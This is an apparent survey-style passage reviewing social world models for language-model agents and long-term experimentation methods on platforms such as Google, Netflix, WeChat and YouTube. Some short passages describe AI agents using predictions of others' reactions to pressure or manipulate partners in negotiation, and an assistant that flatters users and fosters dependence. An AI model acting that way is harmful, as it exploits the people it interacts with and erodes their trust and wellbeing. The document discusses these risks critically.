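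*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the partially observed process from the first section to N agents. Each agent has its own actions and observations, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. The paper leaves out the standard version's single shared reward, so its definition also fits people whose goals conflict.

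They divide each agent's observations into external ones, such as seeing someone leave the room, and introspective ones, which are the agent's own beliefs, goals, values and emotions. Actions can be internal too, for example recalling an earlier quarrel or revising a belief. For an agent i that takes action aᵢ in state s, the social world model makes two predictions:

1. what everyone else will do, p(a₋ᵢ | s);
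2. the next state, p(s′ | s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ).

The first formula leaves out the agent's own action because everyone acts at the same time, so the colleague reacts one step later. When the sender posts the message, the second formula predicts a state in which the colleague has read it and feels accused. Applying the first formula to that state then predicts the reply.

Like Alice and Bob's interests in the third section, the colleague's beliefs affect the reaction. A colleague who accepts the blame for a missed deadline is more likely to apologise than one who blames the sender, even when both read the same message.

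Zhou and colleagues do not learn these probabilities from data. They use the formulas as a guide to what a state should contain, and have a language model write the next state in a fixed format called S³AP (Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol). An entry for the angry message might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Step 3 |
| State | The sender's angry message is in the chat. The joint report is due on Friday. |
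| The sender's observation | Sees all of this. Believes that the colleague ignored a reminder. |
| The colleague's observation | Sees all of this. Never received a reminder, and feels accused. |
| Actions | The sender waits. The colleague types a defensive reply. |

A language model can also fill in this format from an ordinary written account. The researchers tried this on five reading tests about who knows, believes or wants what. Adding the structured version to the story improved the answers in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On FANToM, where people join and leave an ongoing conversation, the average share of conversations with every question answered correctly rose from 39 to 50 per cent. A bulleted list with the same content helped about as much as the computer-readable version, so the benefit probably comes from spelling out who saw what.

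Mistakes in the structured version also caused about 80 per cent of the errors in a sample of 64 wrong answers. A model must keep track of what people already know to predict their reactions, but these tests measure only whether it can keep track.

### One draft and one predicted reaction

To use such predictions in a live conversation, Zhou and colleagues propose an algorithm called Foresee and Act:

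1. The agent drafts an action.
2. A language model predicts one next state in the S³AP format, including how the other person might interpret the draft.
3. The agent revises the draft in the light of this prediction and sends it.

For the angry message, the agent might predict that the colleague will feel accused and copy in the manager, and it would then soften the wording. This is not full planning as described in the earlier sections, because the agent considers only one draft and one possible outcome. It also sends the revised message without predicting the colleague's reaction to it.

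The test was SOTOPIA-hard, the difficult part of a role-play benchmark in which two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4o always played the partner, and an evaluator scored how fully the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. Across 100 simulations, adding a social world model raised scores for most pairings of agent and predictor, by up to 18 per cent, while other pairings stayed about the same or got worse. Skill as an agent was not linked to skill as a predictor. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 on its own and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but other agents did about equally well with either as their predictor, scoring 6.34 with GPT-4.1 and 6.36 with Llama 4.

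The researchers also compared cooperative and competitive scenes, running 100 simulations of each with o1 as the agent and o3 as the predictor. Goal completion scores rose in both, but more in the competitive scenes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent may be using information about the other side's goals. That would make sense, since an opponent has more reason than an ally to keep those goals private. It also makes the result less welcome, because goal completion measures what the agent got, and in a competitive scene part of that may come at the partner's expense.

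The algorithm looks only one step ahead, which makes it a predictor rather than a simulator in Chu and colleagues' classification. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit to save computation and avoid compounding error, and leave longer rollouts as an open question.

### Several possible reactions to one action

A single predicted reaction can also mislead when it is the most likely one. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, illustrate this with a seller who can ask for 90 or 80 dollars. A model that predicts only the likeliest reply forecasts that the buyer will accept either price, so the seller asks for 90. But if the buyer accepts 90 dollars with probability 0.6 and 80 dollars with probability 0.9, the offers are worth

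0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54 dollars and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72 dollars

on average, and the seller should ask for 80. The higher price would be better only if the buyer accepted it with a probability above 0.8.

Pham and colleagues train a model to predict such distributions. They collect the training data from conversations between language models:

1. They save the complete state of a conversation at the point where the agent has to act, including the other characters' private goals.
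2. They carry out the same action 50 times from that state and record what the others say and do before the agent's next turn.
3. For some of the saved states, they let all 50 conversations run to the end.
4. They measure the outcomes, such as revenue or the partner's trust, immediately after the response and, where the conversation continued, at the end.
5. They group the responses into clusters, first by what the partner does (accept, reject, make a counteroffer) and then by similarity of wording.

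The probability pₖ of cluster k is its share of the 50 responses, and its value μₖ for each outcome is the average over its members. One typical response describes each of the largest clusters, and the remaining responses form a residual group. The expected value of an action a is v(a) = Σ pₖμₖ, summed over all clusters.

Suppose the action is suggesting a talk, and in 50 repeats the colleague agrees 30 times, says they are too busy 15 times and answers angrily 5 times. If trust at the end averages 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in these clusters, expected trust is 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.65. A softened message that always gets the same lukewarm reply and leaves trust at 0.65 has the same expected value. An agent that sees only these averages would miss the one-in-ten risk of an angry answer to the suggestion to talk.

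The model is small, with 4 billion parameters. It receives only the information available to the agent, so it has to learn to estimate how likely each hidden goal is from the visible conversation. Pham and colleagues first train it to reproduce the clusters, then continue with reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards accurate probabilities and outcome values. When the agent uses the model, it proposes up to four actions, and the model predicts up to four clusters for each. A filter removes any proposal that another matches or beats on every objective. The agent then receives the expected values and the two most likely responses for each proposal, and chooses one of the remaining proposals.

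### What the distribution improved

The researchers tested the model in five settings: a price negotiation, SOTOPIA, scenes based on film and television scripts, mediation between several parties, and information sharing in groups of three to five. The training data contained nothing from the last two. The table shows one main result each for negotiation, mediation and information sharing.

| Method | Negotiation: customer's gain | Mediation: change in consensus (−1 to 1) | Information sharing: combined score (0 to 1) |
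|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 180.0 | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Agent picks from its own proposals, no predictions | 195.5 | 0.062 | 0.179 |
| Foresee and Act | 188.0 | 0.050 | 0.193 |
| One predicted response per proposal | 206.1 | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| Expected values predicted directly | 208.7 | 0.044 | 0.184 |
| Average of 30 sampled responses | 255.6 | 0.057 | 0.216 |
| Distributional model | 272.8 | 0.063 | 0.251 |

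The distributional model had the best average on 13 of 15 measures. One exception was accuracy on questions about information in the film scenes, where it scored 0.88 and Foresee and Act scored 0.95. The other was the rate of serious privacy violations, which was 24.5 per cent for the final model and 22.8 per cent for the same model before reinforcement learning. The count of 13 overstates the breadth of the evidence because some measures are calculated from others. For example, the combined score for information sharing is calculated from four of the other measures.

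The comparison with Foresee and Act also does not isolate the effect of predicting several futures instead of one, because Foresee and Act used a language model without further training as its predictor, while the distributional model was trained on three of the five settings. The methods in the table's last four rows share the same training conversations, so comparing them is fairer. Even before reinforcement learning, the distributional model did better than 30 sampled responses on all 15 measures. On SOTOPIA, the final version also generated one-sixteenth as much text per proposal and took 1.3 seconds instead of 6.2.

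In mediation, the setting closest to the quarrel in the team, the predictions did little to improve consensus. The distributional model scored 0.0628, compared with 0.0616 for an agent working alone, which picked from its own proposals. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.005. All the other predictors left the parties with less agreement than the agent alone. Yet the judge's rating of the mediator's skill rose from 3.2 out of 5 for the agent alone to 4.3 with the distributional model. An evaluation based on the skill rating would not have shown how little the parties' agreement improved.

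Pham and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time, which shows more directly what the distribution contributes:

| Change to the system | Negotiation: customer's gain | SOTOPIA: goal (0 to 10) | Film scenes: goal (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272.8 | 8.21 | 0.72 |
| Only the most likely response counts | 243.9 | 7.87 | 0.67 |
| All responses count as equally likely | 254.6 | 8.16 | 0.68 |
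| The agent sees the expected values but no responses or probabilities | 272.8 | 7.98 | 0.60 |
| A rule picks the proposal with the highest combined value | 272.8 | 7.96 | 0.69 |

Ignoring the less likely responses lowered the main result in all five settings, as the seller example suggests. Treating all responses as equally likely also lowered it, though only slightly on SOTOPIA. Descriptions of the responses helped in every setting except the negotiation, where only the agent's own payoff counts. The filter usually leaves one best proposal in that setting, so the descriptions cannot affect the choice.

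One SOTOPIA scene shows how descriptions can help. Mia wants quiet for her noise-sensitive dog, and Sophia wants some trees trimmed before her daughter visits. The four proposals had combined values between 0.716 and 0.720, a spread far smaller than the model's typical error of 0.116 for a single outcome on the same scale. With full information, the agent proposed hiring a certified arborist at a quieter time, which led to the best observed result. When it had only the values, it chose the highest-valued proposal, a promise to handle the work. This is one case, but near-ties must be common when a language model proposes four sensible replies.

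Learning 25 outcome measures instead of 5, with the same amount of training, also improved the model's results in the new settings. The combined score for information sharing rose from 0.185 to 0.251, and the change in consensus rose from 0.051 to 0.063. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to track both trust and task success, because learning about one seems to help with the other.

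### From language models to colleagues

All partners in these experiments are language models. Those in the final tests produced none of the training data, so the results show that predictions carry over from some language models to others. Pham and colleagues state that nobody has tested whether they also carry over to people. Predictions are likely to be less accurate for people, since the simulated customers in the previous section complained far less than real ones. A predictor trained on partners like these would learn that angry replies are rare.

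A language model also judges most of the outcomes, including trust, consensus and goal completion. To check its ratings, one of the researchers rated 100 conversations in each of the four judged settings without knowing which method had produced them. The researcher's ratings correlated with the model's at 0.68 to 0.76, which is reasonable agreement, but this check relied on a single rater who worked on the study. The trust ratings also reflect only what a reader infers from a transcript.

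The model's probabilities also need checking, because the study measured how well the model ranks actions and estimates average outcomes, but not whether responses given a 90 per cent probability occur 90 per cent of the time. In the seller example, the choice is wrong if the true chance of selling at 90 dollars is 0.85 instead of 0.6.

Fifty repeats also give little information about rare reactions. If a message has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a lasting rupture, there is about a 78 per cent chance that none of the 50 repeats will include one. A model that learns from thousands of situations may partly compensate by pooling them, but rare responses tend to end up in the residual group, which has no description. As the second section showed, missing a permanent rupture this rare can inflate the predicted value of a relationship by half.

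The "final" outcome in the study is the state at the end of one conversation. The negotiations last at most 12 messages, the SOTOPIA scenes 20 turns and the longest group conversations 60. The judge estimates the state of the relationship between two characters after 20 turns, and the characters do not interact again.

The final values also assume that everyone continues to behave as before. The researchers obtained them by letting the agent finish the conversation without the world model's guidance, but in use the model guides every later turn as well. Despite this mismatch, always choosing the action with the highest value would do at least as well as the unguided agent if the values were exact and the partners' habits fixed (a standard result known as the policy improvement theorem). But the values can still rank the actions wrongly.

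Suppose raising a grievance openly leads to trust of 0.8 if the agent handles the next few turns well and 0.4 if it handles them badly, while avoiding the subject leads to 0.5 either way. If the unguided agent would handle those turns badly, the model gives the open approach a value of 0.4 and recommends avoidance, although an agent with guidance could have reached 0.8. Over several weeks the partner's habits may change too, for instance if they start to suspect that a machine is writing the messages.

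An agent can also use the same predictions for purposes that its partner would object to. In the negotiation, the agent's only objective was its own payoff, so it used forecasts of the partner's reactions only to get a better deal. Pham and colleagues warn that such a model could help an agent pressure or manipulate people, and recommend disclosure, consent and objectives that include the other party's interests.

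### Interactions that continue from scene to scene

Some newer tests link several encounters. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) presents SocialMindChange, in which a language model plays one of four characters through five connected scenes. The model has to shift another character's state of mind towards a goal while staying consistent with how everyone's beliefs and feelings develop. Ten leading models performed on average 54.2 per cent below people. The benchmark dates from January 2026, so current models may do better, but the gap suggests that good results in single scenes are weak evidence of how well a model handles a connected series.

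Another approach lets the agent learn from one episode to the next. Luo (2026), in *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, trains a model with 7 billion parameters on its own records of tasks such as organising a team lunch or settling a birthday budget, then tests it again at three levels of difficulty. This single-author preprint reports gains on all five main measures and no loss of earlier skills. Despite the title, the training changes how the agent acts and does not update a model that predicts what others will do. The characters are also simulated, so the reported gains are limited to a set of exercises and do not show how repeated contact affects a relationship.

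### Predicting trust without writing out the conversation

Generating possible replies takes time, especially when a system simulates many turns. MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models* describes a system called Social-JEPA that predicts how the latent state of a conversation changes, without generating the text. On a crisis helpline, for example, offering a caller a more logical view of the problem may reduce confusion when resistance is low, but backfire when resistance and agitation are high. Social-JEPA would compare strategies such as validating the caller's feelings or reframing the problem over the next few turns, then plan again after each reply.

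*Imagine, Don't Narrate*, a preprint by Daniel Platnick, Marjan Alirezaie and Hossein Rahnama, tests Social-JEPA on LID-Bench, their lab's own set of artificial conversations in which the true values of hidden variables such as trust and resistance are known. It claims that Social-JEPA predicts these variables 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurately as models that generate text, and 1,059 to 2,314 times as fast. It also reports that the text models learn the dynamics internally but lose 89 to 100 per cent of the signal by the fifth step when they put their predictions into words.

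The advantage in speed is plausible, since predicting a short list of numbers takes far less computation than writing several replies. The claim about lost information is harder to generalise, because the text models had only 117 to 350 million parameters. The largest was less than a tenth the size of the model Pham and colleagues used, and in their experiments descriptions of likely responses improved the agent's choices. Both findings can hold, because Pham and colleagues show the text alongside predicted outcome values, while the lab measures how much information remains when the prediction is text alone.

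An unrelated paper also called *Social-JEPA* (2026) studies separately trained models whose latent states match, rather than conversation, but it explains a property that also matters for the helpline. In these models, an encoder f turns an observation into a latent state, and a predictor p forecasts the latent state of a target from that of its context. If f and p together predict perfectly, so do Af and A p(A⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix A. Training therefore does not determine which direction in the latent state represents trust. Researchers can find that direction on LID-Bench by comparing latent states with the known values, but with real callers they would have to ask people or measure trust in some other way.

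### Physical and social prediction in one model

Every system in this section works from text, which leaves out much of what shapes a reaction. A colleague may answer curtly because they are reading the message on a crowded train, and two colleagues may make up after an argument because they share an office. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, argue that one model should predict both physical and social dynamics, because each keeps changing the other. For example, drivers' stress and respect for traffic rules alter how cars move, and a shortage of resources can weaken cooperation or start a conflict.

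Zhang and colleagues propose a state with four kinds of component: the physical environment, each agent's physical state, each agent's social state (such as beliefs and goals), and a social state for every ordered pair of agents. For the team of five, this gives 1 + 5 + 5 + 20 = 31 components. Using ordered pairs makes it possible to represent the sender trusting the colleague more than the colleague trusts the sender, which a single number for the relationship cannot express. Zhang and colleagues also discuss norms and other properties of whole groups, but the formula has no component for them.

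The model would predict the next state of both sides jointly, since two separate models would miss how one side influences the other. Zhang and colleagues add that social causes work differently from physical ones. Whether a promise increases trust depends on culture, earlier promises and how sincere it sounds, and these conditions change over time. A model that learned its rules in one team could therefore fail in another, or in the same team a year later.

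This is a position paper without experiments, and the obstacles it lists are good reason for caution. Hardly any datasets record physical and social events together, and errors in either part of a joint model spread to the other. An assistant that only exchanges text may not need a physical simulation. It could get much of the benefit by asking whether the two colleagues work in the same room and when they will next meet. Researchers could test this with little effort by adding such facts to an existing social world model and checking whether it predicts real colleagues' replies any better.

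## Long-term measurements on deployed platforms

Most of the users and conversation partners in the last two sections were simulated. A large platform can measure how a change affects real users by running an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, waits, and compares the average outcomes of the two groups. The platform doesn't have to model any individual, and the random assignment prevents the kind of reversal that appeared in the loneliness example.

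*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. But the outcomes companies care about most, such as how many people still use the service every day, take quarters or years to develop. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or longer, but companies usually extrapolate from short ones.

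### How users learn to ignore adverts

The best-known long-term experiments come from Google Search. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the adverts people see now change how readily they click on adverts later. They call a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not answer this question. If one group sees more adverts, its clicks relative to the other group's are the product of two factors:

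ratio of clicks = I × L,

where I is the immediate effect of showing more adverts and L is the learned change in people's willingness to click. Suppose the ratio is 1.15 in the first week and 1.12 in the twelfth. Users may have learned to ignore adverts, with L falling to about 0.97. But a change of season or an update elsewhere in the system may equally have lowered I. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove such changes by modelling, because the learned effects are often much smaller than the immediate ones.

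They instead showed both groups the same adverts after a treatment that usually lasted about three months. I is then 1, and any remaining difference between the groups comes from what they saw during the treatment. However, this "post-period" gives no results until the treatment is over.

A second design measures users' learning every day, while it is still happening. Each day, Google draws a new random set of users from a large pool that almost always sees the normal version, and shows them the new version for that day only. They see the same adverts as the long-term treatment group, which has already had weeks of exposure, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of learning.

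For ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, willingness to click moved towards a new level along an exponential curve, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. On such a curve, the share of the final change that has appeared after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the time until half of the change has appeared. Participants in the 2026 workshop estimated a half-life of about a month for the effect of ranking changes on the number of daily users of social media. If that effect follows the same kind of curve, a one-week test picks up 15 per cent of it, a two-week test 28 per cent, and a three-month test 88 per cent.

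*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether users learn to ignore adverts (blindness) or pay attention to them (sightedness) depends on how relevant earlier adverts were and how good the pages they linked to were. In 2011, Google changed its advert auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. A short test might have supported showing more adverts.

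This is a company's account of its own decision, but the measurement behind it is strong. The experiments track browser cookies, so the results may represent people who rarely delete their cookies better than everyone else. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely to follow advert quality so reliably, and that larger treatments produced larger effects. Their models are less certain because they rely on few data points, each of which is a study lasting months. The models also don't cover changes to the page layout, and all the measurements are averages over many users.

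Learning can also continue for much longer than three months. Sigerson and colleagues found that the effects of advert load in an experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. LinkedIn faced the same trade-off between revenue and engagement. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how members' behaviour changes as they see different adverts.

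A developer could test an AI assistant in the same way. One random group would use a version that takes the user's side in quarrels, and another would use a neutral version. After three months, both would get the neutral one. If the first group still asked for angry messages more often than the second, the assistant would have changed its users. The data would not include the colleagues who received those messages or any effects that spread from one user to another.

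### When an early gain turns into a loss

Most workshop participants did not think that effects commonly change sign between a short and a long test. Microsoft's researchers, for example, could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Effects more commonly change in size. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent in the long run.

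The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected often involve the quality of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking, including one against clickbait | More activity after one month, with impressions up about 0.4% | Less activity after two years |
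| YouTube ranks "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Bing deliberately makes its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users return less often |

An assistant that flatters its users probably belongs in this group, because flattery pleases users immediately but may reduce their trust later. A low overall rate of reversals would then do little to reassure a developer testing this kind of change.

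The overall rate of reversals is uncertain. Workshop participants thought that published work overstates how often they happen because reversals are more interesting to read about. But teams also tend to stop tests with very bad early results and reserve long tests for important changes, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues accept that systematic public evidence is scarce. Even if only one test in a hundred reversed, a platform running 10,000 tests a year would have a hundred misleading ones.

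### Estimating a long-term effect from a short test

A surrogate is a short-term measurement used to estimate a long-term effect. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several of them into a surrogate index. Let S be the short-term measurements, such as clicks and visits in the first two weeks, X what the platform knew about the user beforehand, and Y the long-term outcome. The method has two steps:

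1. Using past users whose long-term outcomes are known, estimate μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the average outcome for people with these measurements.
2. In the new experiment, calculate μ for every user and subtract the old version's average from the new version's.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this. First, assignment in the experiment has to be as good as random, given X. Second, the relationship between S, X and Y has to be the same for past users and users in the experiment (comparability). The third assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. It requires that once S and X are known, knowing which version a user had would not improve the prediction of Y. Any effect of the new version on the long-term outcome must therefore come through the short-term measurements.

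Suppose a new feature in an assistant makes its replies more flattering. The true probability that someone still uses the assistant after six months is

0.2 + 0.02 × clicks per week + 0.5 × trust,

with trust between 0 and 1. Among past users, trust averaged 0.6 and was unrelated to clicks. A developer who records only clicks will estimate μ = 0.5 + 0.02 × clicks. The feature raises clicks from 10 to 13 a week and lowers trust from 0.6 to 0.4.

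| | Old version | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention according to the surrogate index | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| True retention | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

The gain from clicks is real, but the index leaves out the ten points lost through trust. If the developer had measured trust in the second week and included it in S, the index would have been correct. Adding measurements makes surrogacy more plausible only if one of them captures what the feature damages.

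*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another problem that arises even when a treatment affects retention only through the short-term measurements. People with plenty of free time may click more and also stay longer, although clicking does nothing to keep them. If past users who clicked three more times a week were six percentage points more likely to stay, the index would predict a six-point gain from autoplay that adds three clicks, but the true gain would be zero. Among users with 13 clicks, those with autoplay would have less free time on average than those without it, because autoplay added three of their clicks. If the treatment also directly harms retention, this confounding can produce the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

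Companies can break the link between a short-term surrogate and a long-term outcome by trying to raise the surrogate. One workshop participant gave the example of engagement on day 7, which might have predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise day-7 engagement without necessarily raising day-60 engagement.

### How well surrogates have performed

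The largest check of the surrogate index comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63, for 1,098 versions tested in those experiments. The index used "auto-surrogates", which are earlier observations of the same outcome. The conclusions agreed in about 95 per cent of cases. But among tests with a significant positive effect on day 63, the index identified only 79 per cent by one of the study's two recall figures and 65 per cent by the other.

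These results are compatible if most tests have no clear effect. Suppose 90 of 100 versions have no detectable effect and the index correctly shows none, while it detects seven of the ten that work. The index then agrees with the long test 97 per cent of the time but misses three of the ten useful changes. This may be good enough for a company that wants to avoid launching bad features. This agreement is much weaker evidence that the index would detect an uncommon harm, and 63 days is still a fairly short time for a relationship.

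*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, the effect on revenue estimated with a surrogate index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by true outcomes had little statistical power. They also cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, in which various observational methods often gave biased long-term estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

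Experts at the workshop generally preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, where random assignment removes the free-time problem. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many relevant ones. Chance can also make short-term and long-term results appear linked, even across tests of changes that do nothing, because a group that happens to contain more active users will look better on both. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and measure the short-term effect in one and the long-term effect in the other.

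The participants also found that the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the outcome of interest, is often hard to improve on. People lose trust in complicated indices when nobody can explain why they changed.

### WeChat's test on two long experiments

A standard surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended, such as a marketing campaign, but most product changes stay in place and keep affecting users after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by predicting in stages. One function predicts a user's later surrogates from earlier ones while the new feature remains in use, and another predicts the outcome. This is a rollout of a very small world model whose state is a few measures of search activity.

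They tested a linear version on two experiments with the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The outcome in both was the number of days per week a person searched.

- The first added shortcuts to recently used apps. It ran for seven weeks with about 1.3 million users. The effect rose sharply for two weeks and then levelled off, and WeChat launched the feature.
- The second showed trending topics in the search box. It ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million users. The effect fluctuated for seven weeks with no visible downward trend, then declined steadily from about the eighth week. WeChat did not launch the feature.

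If a company had decided on the trending topics after seven weeks, the effect measured by then would have given it no warning of the later results. The researchers used the early weeks of each experiment to predict the remaining weeks, then compared the predictions with what happened. The table compares their model with the common practice of assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

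| Experiment and weeks of data used | Bias, surrogate model | Bias, constant effect | Squared error, surrogate model | Squared error, constant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts, 2 weeks | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Shortcuts, 3 weeks | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| Shortcuts, 4 weeks | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Trending topics, 8 weeks | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
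| Trending topics, 9 weeks | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Trending topics, 10 weeks | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The surrogate model was less biased in every comparison, and it captured the direction of the trend. From two weeks of data it predicted an effect of 1.347 in week seven; the true value was 1.278. But in five of the six comparisons it had the larger mean squared error, which reflects both bias and how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the higher variance in the second experiment and consider it acceptable. The extra variance comes from compounding error, which appears here even with millions of users and a state of only five measures. The comparison fits the workshop's view that simple surrogates are hard to improve on, at least for a company that wants the smallest typical error rather than the right trend.

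### Reinforcement learning in production

The methods described so far evaluate a change that someone has already designed. In a few cases, companies have let a recommender choose its own actions by their estimated long-term value. The first obstacle is the number of possible actions, because a platform shows a slate of several items at once. Choosing three items from 20 gives 1,140 possible slates. Ie, Jain and colleagues tested their method SlateQ on YouTube, which had around 100 million videos at the time (*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, 2019).

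SlateQ makes two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from a slate, and both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked, not on the others shown. The value of slate A in state s then splits into values of single items:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i), summed over the items i in A.

P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i, which recommenders already predict. Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value once the user has picked item i. It equals the engagement with that item plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The system only has to learn one value per item instead of one per slate. In simulations, training took about six times as long when the system learned a value for each of 1,140 slates.

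For example, a platform can show a user two of three videos. The probability that the user picks a given video on the slate is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the options, including picking nothing. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and, for simplicity, a value of 0.

| Video | Appeal | Long-term value if picked | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Music | 2 | 4 | 8 |
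| Documentary | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Music and the documentary together are worth (8 + 6)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 3.5. Clickbait with the documentary is worth 14/6 = 2.3, and clickbait with music is worth 16/7 = 2.3. Users pick clickbait most often, but this reduces how often they pick videos that are worth more later.

SlateQ can find the best slate exactly, but the live test used a quicker rule that takes the items with the highest products. In this example, the rule picks clickbait and music, the worst of the three slates, because it ignores how items compete. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has no guarantee but report that it works well in practice.

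The live test ran on the YouTube homepage for three weeks with a small share of users. The researchers kept the existing ranking system and its inputs but replaced the predicted immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over several days. Visits can be far apart, so they discounted later engagement by elapsed time rather than by the number of visits. The change significantly and consistently increased the time users spent engaged in a session, compared with the highly optimised existing system.

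Ie and colleagues tested their system against a strong competitor on a deployed platform. The result is evidence that planning ahead can increase engagement, and much better evidence than a simulation would give. But "long-term" has a narrow meaning here. The system made one step of improvement on the old policy and added up engagement over a limited number of days, and the test ran for three weeks. Ie and colleagues did not report whether users were more satisfied or still came back months later.

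Other companies have trained recommenders on longer-term goals. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained one to minimise the total time between a user's visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised retention in live experiments and that the company launched it fully. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify podcast recommender that optimises listening over months for hundreds of millions of people, and reports better long-term results than a system trained on short-term measures. Both goals are closer to what the companies want than the next click is, but they are still based only on what people do on the platform.

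### Whether coming back means that people benefit

Researchers often treat returning as a sign of satisfaction. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) describe FeedRec, a system developed at the online shop JD.com and tested on synthetic and logged data. They reason that satisfied users come back sooner, so they add a reward of β/v to the system's goal, where v is the number of days between two visits and β sets the scale. A user who returns after ten minutes therefore adds 144 times as much reward as one who returns after a day, although checking a shop every ten minutes looks more like compulsion than satisfaction.

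The name of an outcome can also obscure how it was measured. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a language model chooses varied categories and a reinforcement learner chooses the items. Xia, Peng and Wang define "long-term user satisfaction" as the sum of signals such as clicks or ratings, and they measure it in a simulator, without asking people whether they were satisfied.

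Retention can reveal harms that clicks miss. In the Facebook, YouTube and Bing experiments, people eventually used a service less when its quality fell, even though the early figures had moved the other way. But retention reveals a harm only if users notice it, blame the service for it and can easily leave. Bing's users could judge their search results and had other search engines. Someone whose working relationships get worse after months of flattering advice from an AI assistant may not connect the two, and may turn to the assistant more often because there are fewer colleagues left to ask.

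Suppose 70 of 100 users stay with one version of an assistant. Of those, 63 say it helps and seven want to stop but don't manage to. With another version, 76 stay, of whom 53 say it helps and 23 want to stop. The second version looks better if we measure retention. It might also look better if we measure how much money people would demand to give it up, since a dependent user could demand a great deal.

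To distinguish these cases, platforms have to ask their users, and ask again after the novelty has worn off. A long-running experiment gives them groups to compare. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how researchers used a holdout group at Facebook to study over nine years how adverts affect users' welfare. The company had set up the group to measure the combined effect of many tests. Collis argues for a long study period because people can take time to adjust their behaviour.

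Academic researchers rarely have access to a platform of this kind. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative called POPROX, which has sent personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles to subscribers since January 2025. The subscribers have agreed to take part in research, so outside researchers can change the recommendations and survey the same readers about their experience. Higley and colleagues note that live tests and user studies are still comparatively rare in research on news recommendation. They also found that a non-commercial platform faces some of the same pressure as a company to retain people, since it needs subscribers to study.

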